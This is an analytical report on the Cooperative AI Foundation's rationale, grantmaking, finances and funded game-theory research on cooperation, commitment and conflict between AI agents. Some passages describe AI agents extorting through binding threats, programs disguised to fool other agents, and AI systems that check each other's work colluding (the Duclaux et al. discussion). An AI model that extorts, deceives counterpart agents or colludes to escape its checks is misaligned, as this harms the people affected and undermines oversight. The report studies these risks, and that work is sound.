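The binding promise that solved the purchasing game can also be used for extortion. Suppose A's agent binds itself to show restraint only if B's agent does the same and B's firm pays 1.5 million. If B's firm pays, it keeps 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 million. If it refuses, A's agent hoards and B's firm can get no more than 1 million. So B's firm pays, and A's firm ends up with 4.5 million. The firms avoid hoarding, but A's firm takes three quarters of the profit because its agent committed first. If both agents commit to demanding a payment and neither will make one, they both hoard.

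The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges the problem on its mission page and proposes to address it through differential progress, prioritizing abilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments.

There are some plausible ways to help cooperation more than coercion or deception. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether commitments that several parties make together, such as legal contracts, favour cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone. This seems at least partly right. A firm would never freely sign a contract that lets another firm wreck its warehouse if it doesn't pay, but the other firm could make that threat alone. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that trusted mediators, and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed, would aid honesty more than deception. Human law already makes a similar distinction. Clifton notes that laws typically don't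 let people who make threats ask to be locked up if they fail to carry them out.

Dafoe and colleagues go further and propose that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance, even if gains in coercive skill come with them. They argue, in part, that coercive gains tend to cancel out. If two chess players both train, neither gains much of an advantage, but two people who both get better at cooperating can each do better. They add that, historically, larger cooperative groups seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic ones. They admit that coercive gains cancel out best when coercion only moves wealth around. For destructive abilities, they rely on deterrence and say that nuclear weapons haven't led to more destruction because leaders became more cautious.

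That last step is weak because a single case of deterrence that has held so far isn't much reassurance about agents that may commit quickly and in large numbers. The argument also depends on the gains being widely shared, and a foundation that pays for open research can't control who uses it first. Coercion is also hard to remove from cooperation, since even an ordinary contract works partly through the threat of a penalty.

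Kosoy raised a different problem in a comment on Critch's post. If AI systems aren't properly aligned with their users, it may be better for them to be bad at coordinating. Premise 5 is therefore most convincing for specific tools, such as verification and contracts, used by systems that already do what their principals want. It is more speculative as a claim about cooperative skill in general, and Dafoe and colleagues themselves call it a hypothesis.

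### Conflicts that cause extreme suffering

Some of the people behind this field are especially worried about outcomes worse than a failed deal or a market crash. According to *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) aims to reduce *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The group believes that some of the largest s-risks involve agents who deliberately cause great suffering, and that making powerful AI systems more cooperative is one of the most promising ways to reduce them.

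An AI system could cause suffering on purpose without enjoying cruelty. A threat works when its target badly wants to avoid the threatened outcome, so a blackmailer has a reason to threaten others whose welfare the target cares about. If the target refuses to give in and the blackmailer has committed itself to acting, the suffering happens although neither side wanted it. Carrying out the threat is wasteful even for the blackmailer, which has to use resources to cause the harm and may face retaliation. Clifton counts extortion by powerful agents, and the execution of their threats, among the possible disasters of failed cooperation.

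This concern favours early work more strongly than ordinary worries about bad bargains do. Firms that lose money in one round of purchasing can change their agents before the next, but people may get no second chance after a catastrophic threat. The remedies also tend to be part of how agents are designed. Clifton mentions *surrogate goals*, where developers would give an agent an extra goal that it can fail to achieve without harm, in the hope that blackmailers would threaten that goal instead of something that matters. Developers would have to add the goal, and know whether it works, before the threat arrives. Companies have little commercial reason to find out, because the situation may never arise in normal use.

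Skeptics can fairly reply that the concern rests on chains of speculation, with no record of past cases from which to estimate the odds. At most, the argument shows that the stakes would be enormous if the scenario were realistic, and a funder who multiplies enormous stakes by a guessed probability can justify nearly anything. Blackmailers might also learn something from research on commitment, so premise 5 matters more here than anywhere else.

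The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that making powerful systems more cooperative is valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future, whatever they think about suffering. The foundation's mission page doesn't mention extreme suffering, and the five premises don't require a concern about it. But that concern does affect which projects look best. A funder who worries mainly about threats being carried out would put work on commitments and blackmail well ahead of better translation tools, even if the tools were certain to help many people sooner.

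### Which premises need a long horizon

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 support short-term work at least as well as long-term work. If agents with different principals are already interacting, researchers can now study the harm those agents do to each other. Shared tests are a public good whether they become useful next year or in 2040, and a funder has to worry about threats in either case. Someone could accept all four premises and fund only tests of this year's agents.

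Premise 4 is the main support for the long horizon. Without it, the sensible policy would be to wait until the important systems exist and study those. Clifton's point that losses grow with capability makes later systems more important, but it doesn't show that anyone can help with them today. Kosoy made the related point that if work on making many systems safe together can't get far until work on making single systems safe reaches some milestone, it makes sense to concentrate on single systems for now.

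The two arguments for starting early that don't rely on old results also support different grants. The worry that bad norms and protocols will become entrenched is a reason to fund research that can be used soon. The effects may last for decades, but the research has to reach engineers while they are still choosing, which could be within a few years. Critch's argument about governance demands is much closer to what the foundation means by long-term. Counted from 2020, his 10 to 30 years run from 2030 to 2050, and a test could go unused for much of that time and still be worth having, unless advanced AI arrives too soon for anyone to use it.

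## How grants are chosen and where the money has gone

Someone who accepts the case for early research still has to choose between proposals. On its mission page, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists three considerations, which it shares with a growing number of philanthropic organisations:

- Importance: is the research area likely to contribute a lot to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, for the benefit of all?
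- Neglectedness: would someone else probably do the work anyway?
- Tractability: does the area lend itself especially well to progress?

Academics judge tractability in much the same way as the foundation, but they judge importance differently. Game theorists may value a theorem because it settles an old question. To rank highly with the foundation, the theorem should also help people build more cooperative AI systems.

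The foundation doesn't give a formula for combining the three, but one common approach is to multiply them. Suppose a project on negotiation would produce 10 units of benefit if it worked, has a 50% chance of working, and has a 90% chance of happening soon without the grant. The grant is worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A duller project on verifying promises might produce only 4 units, with the same chance of working but a 20% chance of happening soon anyway. That grant is worth 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6, about three times as much. The numbers in such a calculation are guesses, and the foundation notes that scientific progress is hard to predict and that curiosity often drives great research.

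The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* adds two more tests for individual proposals, risk and cost-effectiveness. Differential progress is relevant to the risk test, which includes whether the project might contribute to more dangerous systems. The impact test is demanding, because reviewers ask whether the project could be among the most important work in cooperative AI right now.

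### An invented proposal under the 2025 rules

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher, two years after her PhD, wants to find out whether purchasing agents built on different language models keep their promises to each other. She plans to have the agents trade repeatedly while she varies how much they could gain by cheating and counts the broken promises.

Under the rules in *Research Grants 2025*, she first sends the Cooperative AI Foundation a pre-proposal of up to two pages, with a total budget and a project length. She must choose at least one research area from a list. Her study fits one of the two highest-priority areas, which covers the "propensities" of AI systems, meaning what they tend to do. The other covers their capabilities.

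Her agents work for different firms, so her study addresses the kind of problem the foundation wants to fund. If both agents worked for the same firm and shared its goal, her chances would drop sharply, because the foundation believes the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives. If she wanted to study only whether one agent obeys its own firm, which is an alignment problem, the foundation generally wouldn't consider the proposal.

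She might have trouble meeting the scale criterion. The foundation looks for a clear path to very large-scale benefits and cites coordination between self-driving cars as too narrow. A study about buying components could look equally narrow, so she would do better to design a test of promises that works for many kinds of deal, with purchasing as the first case. If she planned to produce negotiating software that companies would pay for, she would probably fail the neglectedness criterion.

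Reviewers would also ask about risk, since a developer could learn from her results which false promises other agents believe. She could offer to withhold the most successful ones and publish only how often they worked.

The early-career track funds projects of up to 12 months and £100,000 in which one person does most of the work. The foundation allows overheads of up to 10% of direct costs, so an applicant with direct costs of £84,000 could add £8,400, for a total of £92,400. If her university required 25%, the overheads would be £21,000 and the total £105,000, which would break both the overhead rule and the £100,000 cap. A larger team could apply on the main track, which has no fixed limit on cost. Past grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

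Shortlisted applicants write a full proposal, receive detailed comments and can revise it before the final decision. Applicants rejected on their two-page submission should not expect feedback. Reviewers on this track also consider how much the grant would help a promising researcher's career.

### Three awards from 350 applications

The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted many of these rules in response to its experience in 2024. According to its accounts, it set four deadlines between January and October that year, received a little over 350 applications and funded three (less than 1%), for a total of £657,000. Two other projects, worth about £170,000 together, were awaiting revisions. If both succeeded, the rate would rise to about 1.4%.

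Lack of money wasn't the reason. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who helps run the Cooperative AI Foundation's grant programme, wrote in its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* that the awards came to less than half of the 2024 grant budget. The budget must therefore have been more than £1.3 million.

The vagueness of the call seems to explain much of the low rate. The foundation had deliberately made the scope as inclusive as possible, but a large majority of the proposals still fell outside it, and many of the rest didn't match its priorities. Tilli attributed this to poor communication by the foundation. She gave no exact share, but if 80% of applications were out of scope, three awards among the remaining 70 would be a higher but still low rate of about 4%.

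The foundation also set a high standard. It approved three proposals, one after a revision and the other two with conditions.

It is harder to tell whether there were too few suitable researchers. The unspent money fits that explanation. So does Tilli's remark that several applicants with promising ideas never resubmitted, despite the foundation's encouragement, though they may have found funding elsewhere. But the PhD fellowship that opened in autumn 2024 attracted 150 applications, and the foundation considered 30% of them relevant and of high quality. It offered places to 16 people, eight of them with full funding. Fellowships and research grants are judged by different standards, but these figures suggest that many students understood the field well enough to apply sensibly. The shortage may have been of established researchers willing to move their laboratories' work into the field.

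The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows chosen from 240 applications, and says applications rose 35% from the first cohort. Compared with the 150 applications in the accounts, the increase is 60%. The foundation may have counted the two years differently.

Turning down so many people also took a lot of work. The foundation had an average of six employees in 2024 and had to hire contractors to help with the first reviews. Outside senior researchers on the grantmaking committee made the final recommendations to the trustees. These researchers had other jobs, the committee's membership changed between rounds, and Tilli saw a lack of direct accountability for the decisions. The foundation also wrote detailed feedback for many rejected applicants. Applicants with little chance of funding often took the feedback as encouragement and applied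 again.

For 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed specific research areas, split the review into two stages and planned two rounds a year instead of four. It moved the final recommendations from outside advisers to its own staff. Advisers still check the shortlist and the staff's recommendations, and can make independent recommendations to the trustees.

The foundation also accepted a greater risk of rejecting good proposals early, even though it can't find enough of them. Tilli argued that exceptional proposals are easy to recognise. The foundation could cut the effort it spent on early reviews by about 40% and use the time to help the best applicants improve. This is plausible, but nobody can check it without finding out what became of the rejected proposals.

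The Cooperative AI Foundation probably made more grants in 2025 than in 2024, when it made three. Its grant list of July 2025 includes three grants that start in 2025 and mentions four more made that year, without naming them. Some of these seven may have started as 2024 applications. The foundation doesn't appear to have published how many people applied in 2025, so outsiders can't calculate a new acceptance rate. Its list of blog posts includes no other research call before the joint fund of June 2026, so it may have held only one of the two planned rounds.

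Leaving half a budget unspent can be sensible if better proposals will come later. A year's delay matters little for work meant for 2040, but a lot for work that engineers need by 2028.

### Income and spending

The low number of awards shows up in the accounts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's audited figures for the two years are:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income | £1,970,726 | £2,368,177 |
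| Total spending | £2,345,257 | £1,731,887 |
| All grants | £1,811,577 | £1,028,238 |
| Grants to institutions | £1,801,577 | £750,096 |
| PhD fellowships | none listed | £278,142 |
| Staff costs | £165,473 | £381,545 |
| Events | £148,313 | £249,931 |
| Reserves at year end | £2,084,607 | £2,720,897 |

Grants fell by 43%, from £1.81 million to £1.03 million in 2024. Research funding fell more steeply, because the 2024 total includes the new fellowships. Grants to institutions fell by 58%. The foundation usually records a grant in full in the year it makes the offer, so these figures reflect its decisions more closely than its payments.

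Meanwhile, staff costs more than doubled. Grants made up 77% of spending in 2023 and 59% in 2024. I don't read this as waste, since the foundation was also building a summer school, an online course and its own research team, and one or two large awards can greatly change a small funder's total. But research spending did not rise pound for pound with income in 2024.

The foundation aims to hold at least three months of operating costs in reserve, or about £150,000. At the end of 2024 it had about £2.7 million, about 18 times that much, in cash rather than in interest-bearing accounts. At 4% interest, that money would earn about £109,000 a year, enough to pay for one more early-career grant.

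The Charity Commission's *Financial history* begins in 2022, when the foundation received £2.42 million, spent £92,000 and made no grants to institutions. The foundation's two earliest published grants date from 2021, before it became a registered charity in December 2022. Its funder may have paid for them directly, or the foundation may have recorded them in a different year.

That record ends in 2024. A company-data site lists the Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts to 31 December 2025 as filed but gives no figures. Those accounts should show whether the new process led the foundation to spend the money.

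### The published grants

The table combines the grants on the Cooperative AI Foundation's December 2024 and July 2025 lists. The last column marks the projects whose descriptions mention language models.

| Recipient | Sum | Dates | Subject | Language models |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | Decision and game theory for cooperation (FOCAL) | |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 | New laboratory for multi-agent learning (FLAIR) | |
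| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | 2023–2024 | Contest on cooperating with unfamiliar agents | |
| Akbir Khan, University College London | £10,000 | 2023 | Steering how other agents learn | |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–2025 | Defining and signalling intentions | |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–2025 | When groups of learning agents start to cooperate | |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | Cooperation and negotiation in conversation | Yes |
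| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | 2024 | Stackelberg equilibria | |
| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–2025 | Aligning an AI system with a group of people | |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–2025 | How people judge helping and hindering | |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–2026 | Measuring cooperation among competing algorithms | Yes |
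| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | 2024–2026 | How cooperative norms emerge | Yes |
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | 2024–2025 | Adapting quickly to new teams | |
| Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | 2024–2027 | Support for humanitarian negotiators | Yes |
| Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 | How AI agents acquire goals such as spite | |
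| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | SEK 639,830 | 2025–2026 | Measuring coercive capabilities | |
| SIPRI | SEK 373,000 | 2025 | Risks to peace from interacting agents | |

The 17 grants total roughly $3.7 million. Researchers can apply from anywhere in the world, but American universities received 11 of the grants and more than four fifths of the money. The other six grants went to Europe.

The three awards from the 2024 round probably went to Michigan, Kleiman-Weiner at Washington and Doshi-Velez at Harvard. They total $854,705, or about £657,000 at $1.30 to the pound, which is close to the exchange rate that autumn. Hatz received the first grant on the early-career track. She is an associate professor, so the foundation seems to define "early-career" broadly.

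Four of the 17 descriptions mention language models, and the earliest of those projects started in 2023. Only three study how language models themselves cooperate, because Doshi-Velez plans to use the models mainly to extract information from negotiation files. The table leaves out some smaller payments. In 2024 the foundation paid £54,544 to MATS and £14,533 to PIBBSS, two programmes for early-career researchers. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) reports that one of the scholars developed a way to measure the power of language-model agents.

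These counts end in July 2025, by which time the Cooperative AI Foundation had made at least 21 grants, including the four unnamed ones. The older grant list on its blog is now dated 20 April 2026, which suggests that the foundation has added to it.

### One main funder

Macroscopic Ventures' commitment of $11.4 million over four years averages $2.85 million a year. The arrangement lets staff plan several years ahead and back unfashionable work, and the Charity Commission's figures show no spending on fundraising from 2022 to 2024. The reserves at the end of 2024 would have covered about 19 months of spending at that year's rate. If Macroscopic stopped paying, existing grantees would probably be safe, but new research would soon suffer.

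Macroscopic's influence as a funder is hard to measure. Jesse Clifton, who works there, is one of the trustees who decide on the larger grants. Some awards, such as Hatz's on coercion and Taylor's on spite, closely fit Macroscopic's concern about severe conflict. Taylor's grant went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's research agenda in 2020. Clifton joined the board only a month before that grant appeared on a list, so he may not have been a trustee when the board approved it.

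The list of grants looks broader than Macroscopic's own priorities. A funder interested only in catastrophic threats would be unlikely to spend $500,000 on how people judge helping and hindering, or $213,707 on humanitarian negotiators. Researchers whose ideas Macroscopic disliked might still hesitate to apply, and the list would not show that. The joint fund of June 2026 brings in money from other sources, but one of them, Google DeepMind, has its own interests.

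### Advisers who hold grants

Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques, three of the seven advisers on the Cooperative AI Foundation's mission page, lead projects in the table. Their grants total about $1.2 million, a little under a third of the published total. Khan, who received £10,000 in 2023, is now an affiliate. Four of the seven advisers, including Jaques, also work for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

The page doesn't give the dates when advisers joined. The foundation may have recruited some of them after funding their work, in which case they had no influence as advisers over their own awards, but they might have had some if they were already advising it. All three grants started by 2023, before the 2024 open round in which advisers made the final recommendations. The accounts' statement about related-party transactions doesn't settle the question, since it covers only 2024 and advisers don't normally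 count as related parties.

The Cooperative AI Foundation allows its advisers, affiliates and contractors to apply for grants. In its 2025 rules, it promises to manage conflicts of interest according to its policies and to give external reviewers an important role in assessing these applications. The Charity Commission's *Governance* page lists a policy on conflicting interests and another on trustees' conflicts, but gives only their titles. The grant rules don't specify whether an adviser who applies must leave the discussion, or who replaces them.

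External review helps, but in a field this small, reviewers may know an adviser who applies well, and some will want grants from the foundation themselves. Banning advisers from applying would make the foundation lose either good advisers or good applicants, because the people best able to judge this research are often also the best able to do it. A less restrictive option would be to publish, next to each grant, any role the recipient had at the foundation when it made the award and who stayed out of the decision.

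## Grants for theory on bargaining, commitment and conflict

Most of the foundation's theoretical work comes from two laboratories, Vincent Conitzer's FOCAL at Carnegie Mellon and Jakob Foerster's FLAIR at Oxford. Much of their research is about why agents that reason well still end up in conflict.

### Why rational parties fight

A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes the prize and each side loses 10. A is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. The two are equally likely, and only A knows which is true. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

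A strong A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and a weak A expects 40 − 10 = 30. B therefore has two sensible offers:

- Offer 70. A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 30.
- Offer 30. A weak A accepts and B keeps 70. A strong A fights, and B expects 20 − 10 = 10. The average is 40.

So B offers 30, and half the time the two sides fight and destroy 20 between them. B would make the generous offer only if it thought the probability that A was strong was above two thirds.

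A strong A can't prevent the fight by announcing its strength, because a weak A would gain 40 by making the same announcement if B believed it. If B could verify A's strength, it would offer 70 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one. B's expected payoff would then be 50, and no one would fight. In this version B gets the whole benefit, so A has no reason to spend resources on a way to prove its strength.

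The example assumes that both sides will keep to a settlement, but much of the research that follows is about commitment.

### Tracing papers to grants

It is hard to say how much of this research the foundation paid for. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced its $500,000 for FOCAL, it said the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, would give the laboratory another $3 million. The foundation's share was about a seventh of the total, and its own money came from the same funder. The foundation says its grant to FLAIR, at Oxford, allowed the laboratory to add its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt.

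A paper by someone at FOCAL or FLAIR therefore may not be a result of the foundation's grant. The paper's acknowledgments are a better guide than the author's affiliation, although they rarely show what would have happened without the money.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software can make verification easier, because an owner can hand over the program that will act. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* for this situation. Each owner submits a program that takes the other owner's program as input and chooses an action. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither owner gains by changing only their own program.

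In the purchasing game, both firms could submit a program that orders what the firm needs if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise hoards. If both do, each earns 3. If one firm submits anything else, the other firm's program hoards, and the firm that deviated earns at most 1. So restraint is now an equilibrium, even though the firms play a Prisoner's Dilemma only once.

The weakness is that one extra space in the code makes the other program hoard. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

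DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will. Critch and his colleagues showed that if two copies of DupocBot can search for long enough proofs, both find one and cooperate, even though the requirement seems circular.

FOCAL's leaders, Conitzer and the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, have also worked on a different approach. In a 2023 paper with Vojtěch Kovařík, they analysed games in which players can simulate each other. Simulation doesn't require formal proofs, but if two programs each start by simulating the other, they may never finish.

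All of this assumes that a program has complete information about its opponent. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) relaxed that assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by giving each program only a probability estimate of which opponent it faces. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. None of the team lists FOCAL or FLAIR as an affiliation.

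Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in these experiments to model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, and they conclude that designers may need to control what such systems can learn about one another. Purchasing agents that can read each other's code could form a buyers' cartel in the same way. A funder that wants agents to be transparent to each other would need to say which agents and for what purpose.

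A language model can't easily play this kind of game directly, because no one knows how to prove much about how a model with billions of parameters will behave. But it can write a short program to play for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, with support from the foundation and three other funders.

The researchers first tested whether models can read strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after they hid the informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled nearly every name in the code.

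The purchasing game gives a rough idea of whether that is good enough. Suppose A's agent reads B's program, predicts correctly with probability *q* whether it will show restraint, and shows restraint only if it expects B's program to. An honest program earns B's firm an average of 3*q*. A hoarding program disguised as an honest one earns 5 when A's agent misreads it and 1 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4*q*. The honest program earns more when *q* is above five sevenths, or about 71%. An accuracy of 88% would be enough, but the programs in the test came from a public library, whereas B's programmers would be writing code specifically to fool A's agent.

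Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and then relied mainly on the history of play. When the researchers simulated competition between types of agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations could be stable. In a harder coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over.

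Each program played the base game for ten rounds and the agents then met again, so ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation. The experiment shows that models can write and read such programs, but it is weaker evidence that reading code makes them cooperate. Firms would also need some assurance that the program they inspected is the one that runs.

### Making conflict less destructive

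Binding promises don't help if the parties can't agree on what to promise. In Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss over who gets to drive straight, since both think they would do better without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) makes a similar point about someone who can either let two players play Chicken or give them $5 each. That person would have to predict how the two would play before knowing which option was better.

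Making fights less damaging without addressing the dispute itself can leave both sides worse off. In the bargaining example, suppose a fight does 25 of damage to each side instead of 10. A strong A now expects only 55 from fighting. B can offer 55 and keep 45, which is better than the 40 it would expect from a low offer, so no one fights. If the damage then falls to 10, B goes back to the low offer and a strong A fights. B's average falls from 45 to 40, and A's falls from 55 to 50.

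Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements* in 2022 to avoid this trap. A safe Pareto improvement replaces one game with another that has the same strategic structure but better payoffs. Whatever the players would have done in the original game, nobody ends up worse off, and in at least one case somebody ends up better off. In the 2022 version, principals make this replacement by changing the goals they give to the delegates who play for them.

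*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Player 2 has an extra option, conceding, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it alone, because swerving is always better. The players agree to each secretly write down "dare" or "swerve" and then act according to the table.

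| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 2 concedes and 1 pays 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 2 concedes and 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 2 concedes and 1 pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them, so a player with a reason to dare in the original game has the same reason to write "dare" in the new one. The players may still clash, but each then loses 2 instead of 9, and they don't have to agree on who would have swerved.

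The method assumes that players never choose an option when another would be better for them whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. The players also need a way to make their agreement binding and, in this example, to pay each other.

Without the option to concede, the example no longer works. Every outcome except the crash then gives the players a total of 6, the most they can get, so none of these outcomes can improve for one player without getting worse for the other. Player 1's payoffs of 5 and 1 therefore have to stay as they are. A "multiply and add" rule that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, including the crash payoff of −9. So even with payments between the players, the method can't make the crash less bad in this plain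 version of Chicken, although this is the sort of game where people would want it to.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players create a contract that pays out depending on what they write down, and sell it to an outsider, much as people buy insurance. They prove that this makes a safe improvement possible in almost any game in which the players' payoffs don't add up to a fixed total. They also tested their methods on randomly generated games and found that payments between players made safe improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did. Random games aren't a sample of real disputes, though, and an insurer might reasonably worry that players could deliberately cause the loss they are insured against.

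The paper is connected to the foundation through Oesterheld, whose earlier work the foundation supported. FOCAL's grant ended in 2025, and the 2026 paper lists Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation without mentioning the laboratory. The paper looks more like a continuation of research that the grant helped than a direct result of the grant.

Agents that can read each other's code could also arrange safe improvements themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes *renegotiation*, in which programs first work out what their default strategies would do. If those strategies would clash, both programs switch to an outcome that is better for both sides.

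For language-model agents, the assumption about equivalent games is the most doubtful. A model's training data includes a great deal about Chicken, and the model may play differently when the labels and payoffs change. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that some models cooperated much less when a prompt described how different two agents were instead of how similar. Their study used a different kind of game, but a model that is this sensitive to wording might play a disguised game of Chicken differently from the original.

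The evidence on binding payments is more encouraging. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Emanuel Tewolde (2026), a PhD fellow of the foundation, compares ways of getting six language models to cooperate. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation), he reports an average of 0.07 without any help and 0.80 when the models could sign contracts with payments attached. Reputation systems scored no higher than 0.32, although in theory all the methods he compared could support cooperation. The models seem able to use enforceable payments, at least when the aim is to cooperate outright. A safe improvement is harder to test, because the models must still play a game in which they might clash.

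### Cooperation based on similarity

Agents rarely have full access to each other's code, and companies have good reasons not to grant it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) asked whether agents could cooperate if they saw only one number measuring how different their policies are. Oesterheld and Conitzer thank the Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures, as Macroscopic was then called, for funding. Foerster's laboratory is among the paper's affiliations.

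Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other side gets 0. Each principal chooses a threshold for its agent. Each agent then receives a measured difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The agent cooperates if this difference is no higher than its own threshold.

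If both principals choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9. Its agent then defects 20% of the time, which raises the principal's payoff by 0.2. But the other agent detects the difference and defects 10% of the time, which lowers that payoff by 0.3. The principal ends up 0.1 worse off, and other reductions would also leave it worse off.

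The result depends on the payoffs. If a lone hoarder in the purchasing game earns 5 instead of 4, a firm can gain by cheating under the same measure of difference. By lowering its threshold to 0.75, it raises its average payoff from 3 to 3.125. To prevent this, the firms would need a measure that responds more sharply to small differences.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure exists for any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other player could force on it. The proof allows a measure with only two values, "match" and "no match", which has the same weakness as the program that cooperates only with exact copies. They also show that in certain symmetric games, under reasonable conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, so they don't have to bargain over which cooperative outcome to choose.

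They then tested the idea with small neural networks, in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs without pretraining, the networks ended up close to mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of these runs, and the average score across all 28 was about −2.77. They cooperated almost fully after the pretraining but lost some of that cooperation while training against each other.

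Kundu and colleagues told each of nine language models how similar it was to the other player, and took ten samples for each decision. Three of the five authors are at FOCAL. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, and never at higher similarities.

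Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. In the purchasing game, this reasoning favours restraint when the score is above one third, if the model assumes that a player who doesn't make the same choice will hoard. If it assumes that such a player will do the opposite of whatever it does, the threshold rises to five sevenths. Kundu and colleagues saw models make both assumptions, so two models given the same score could reach different decisions for understandable reasons.

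A more serious problem is that Google's and Anthropic's models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. The theory works because an agent that starts to cheat becomes measurably different from the other one. If the score doesn't track behaviour, it can't protect against cheating, and a firm could advertise a high score and hoard. Models that judged similarity by reading each other's reasoning tended to rate themselves as highly similar. Language-model agents would therefore need a score from a source they can trust, and would need to ignore all other scores.

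Large groups make this harder still. Kundu and colleagues developed a theory of agents that expect similar agents to change strategy along with them. For two agents with a similarity of 95%, any equilibrium falls short of the best result they could achieve with identical strategies by at most 5% of the game's payoff range. With ten agents, the theory guarantees only that the shortfall is at most about 37%.

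### Steering how another agent learns

In the research described so far, principals choose a policy and agents carry it out. *Opponent shaping* applies to agents that are still learning. An agent shapes its opponent when its actions change what the opponent learns to do later.

Suppose the two purchasing agents trade every month. A's agent hoards after any month in which B's agent hoarded, and after any other month it shows restraint with a probability of 60%. B's agent has no information about this plan and tries different habits to find which earns the most. Constant hoarding earns it 1 a month, alternating earns 1.7 and constant restraint earns 1.8, so it settles on restraint. A's firm then averages 3.8 a month. Both firms do better than under mutual hoarding, but A's agent has taught B's agent to accept a poor deal.

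Foerster helped develop opponent shaping in 2018, before the foundation existed. The early methods needed inside information about the opponent and could account for only a few steps ahead. A 2022 method called M-FOS avoided both problems by treating the opponent's whole learning process as a game to play well. Schroeder de Witt, whose position the foundation's grant supported, co-wrote the M-FOS paper with three others.

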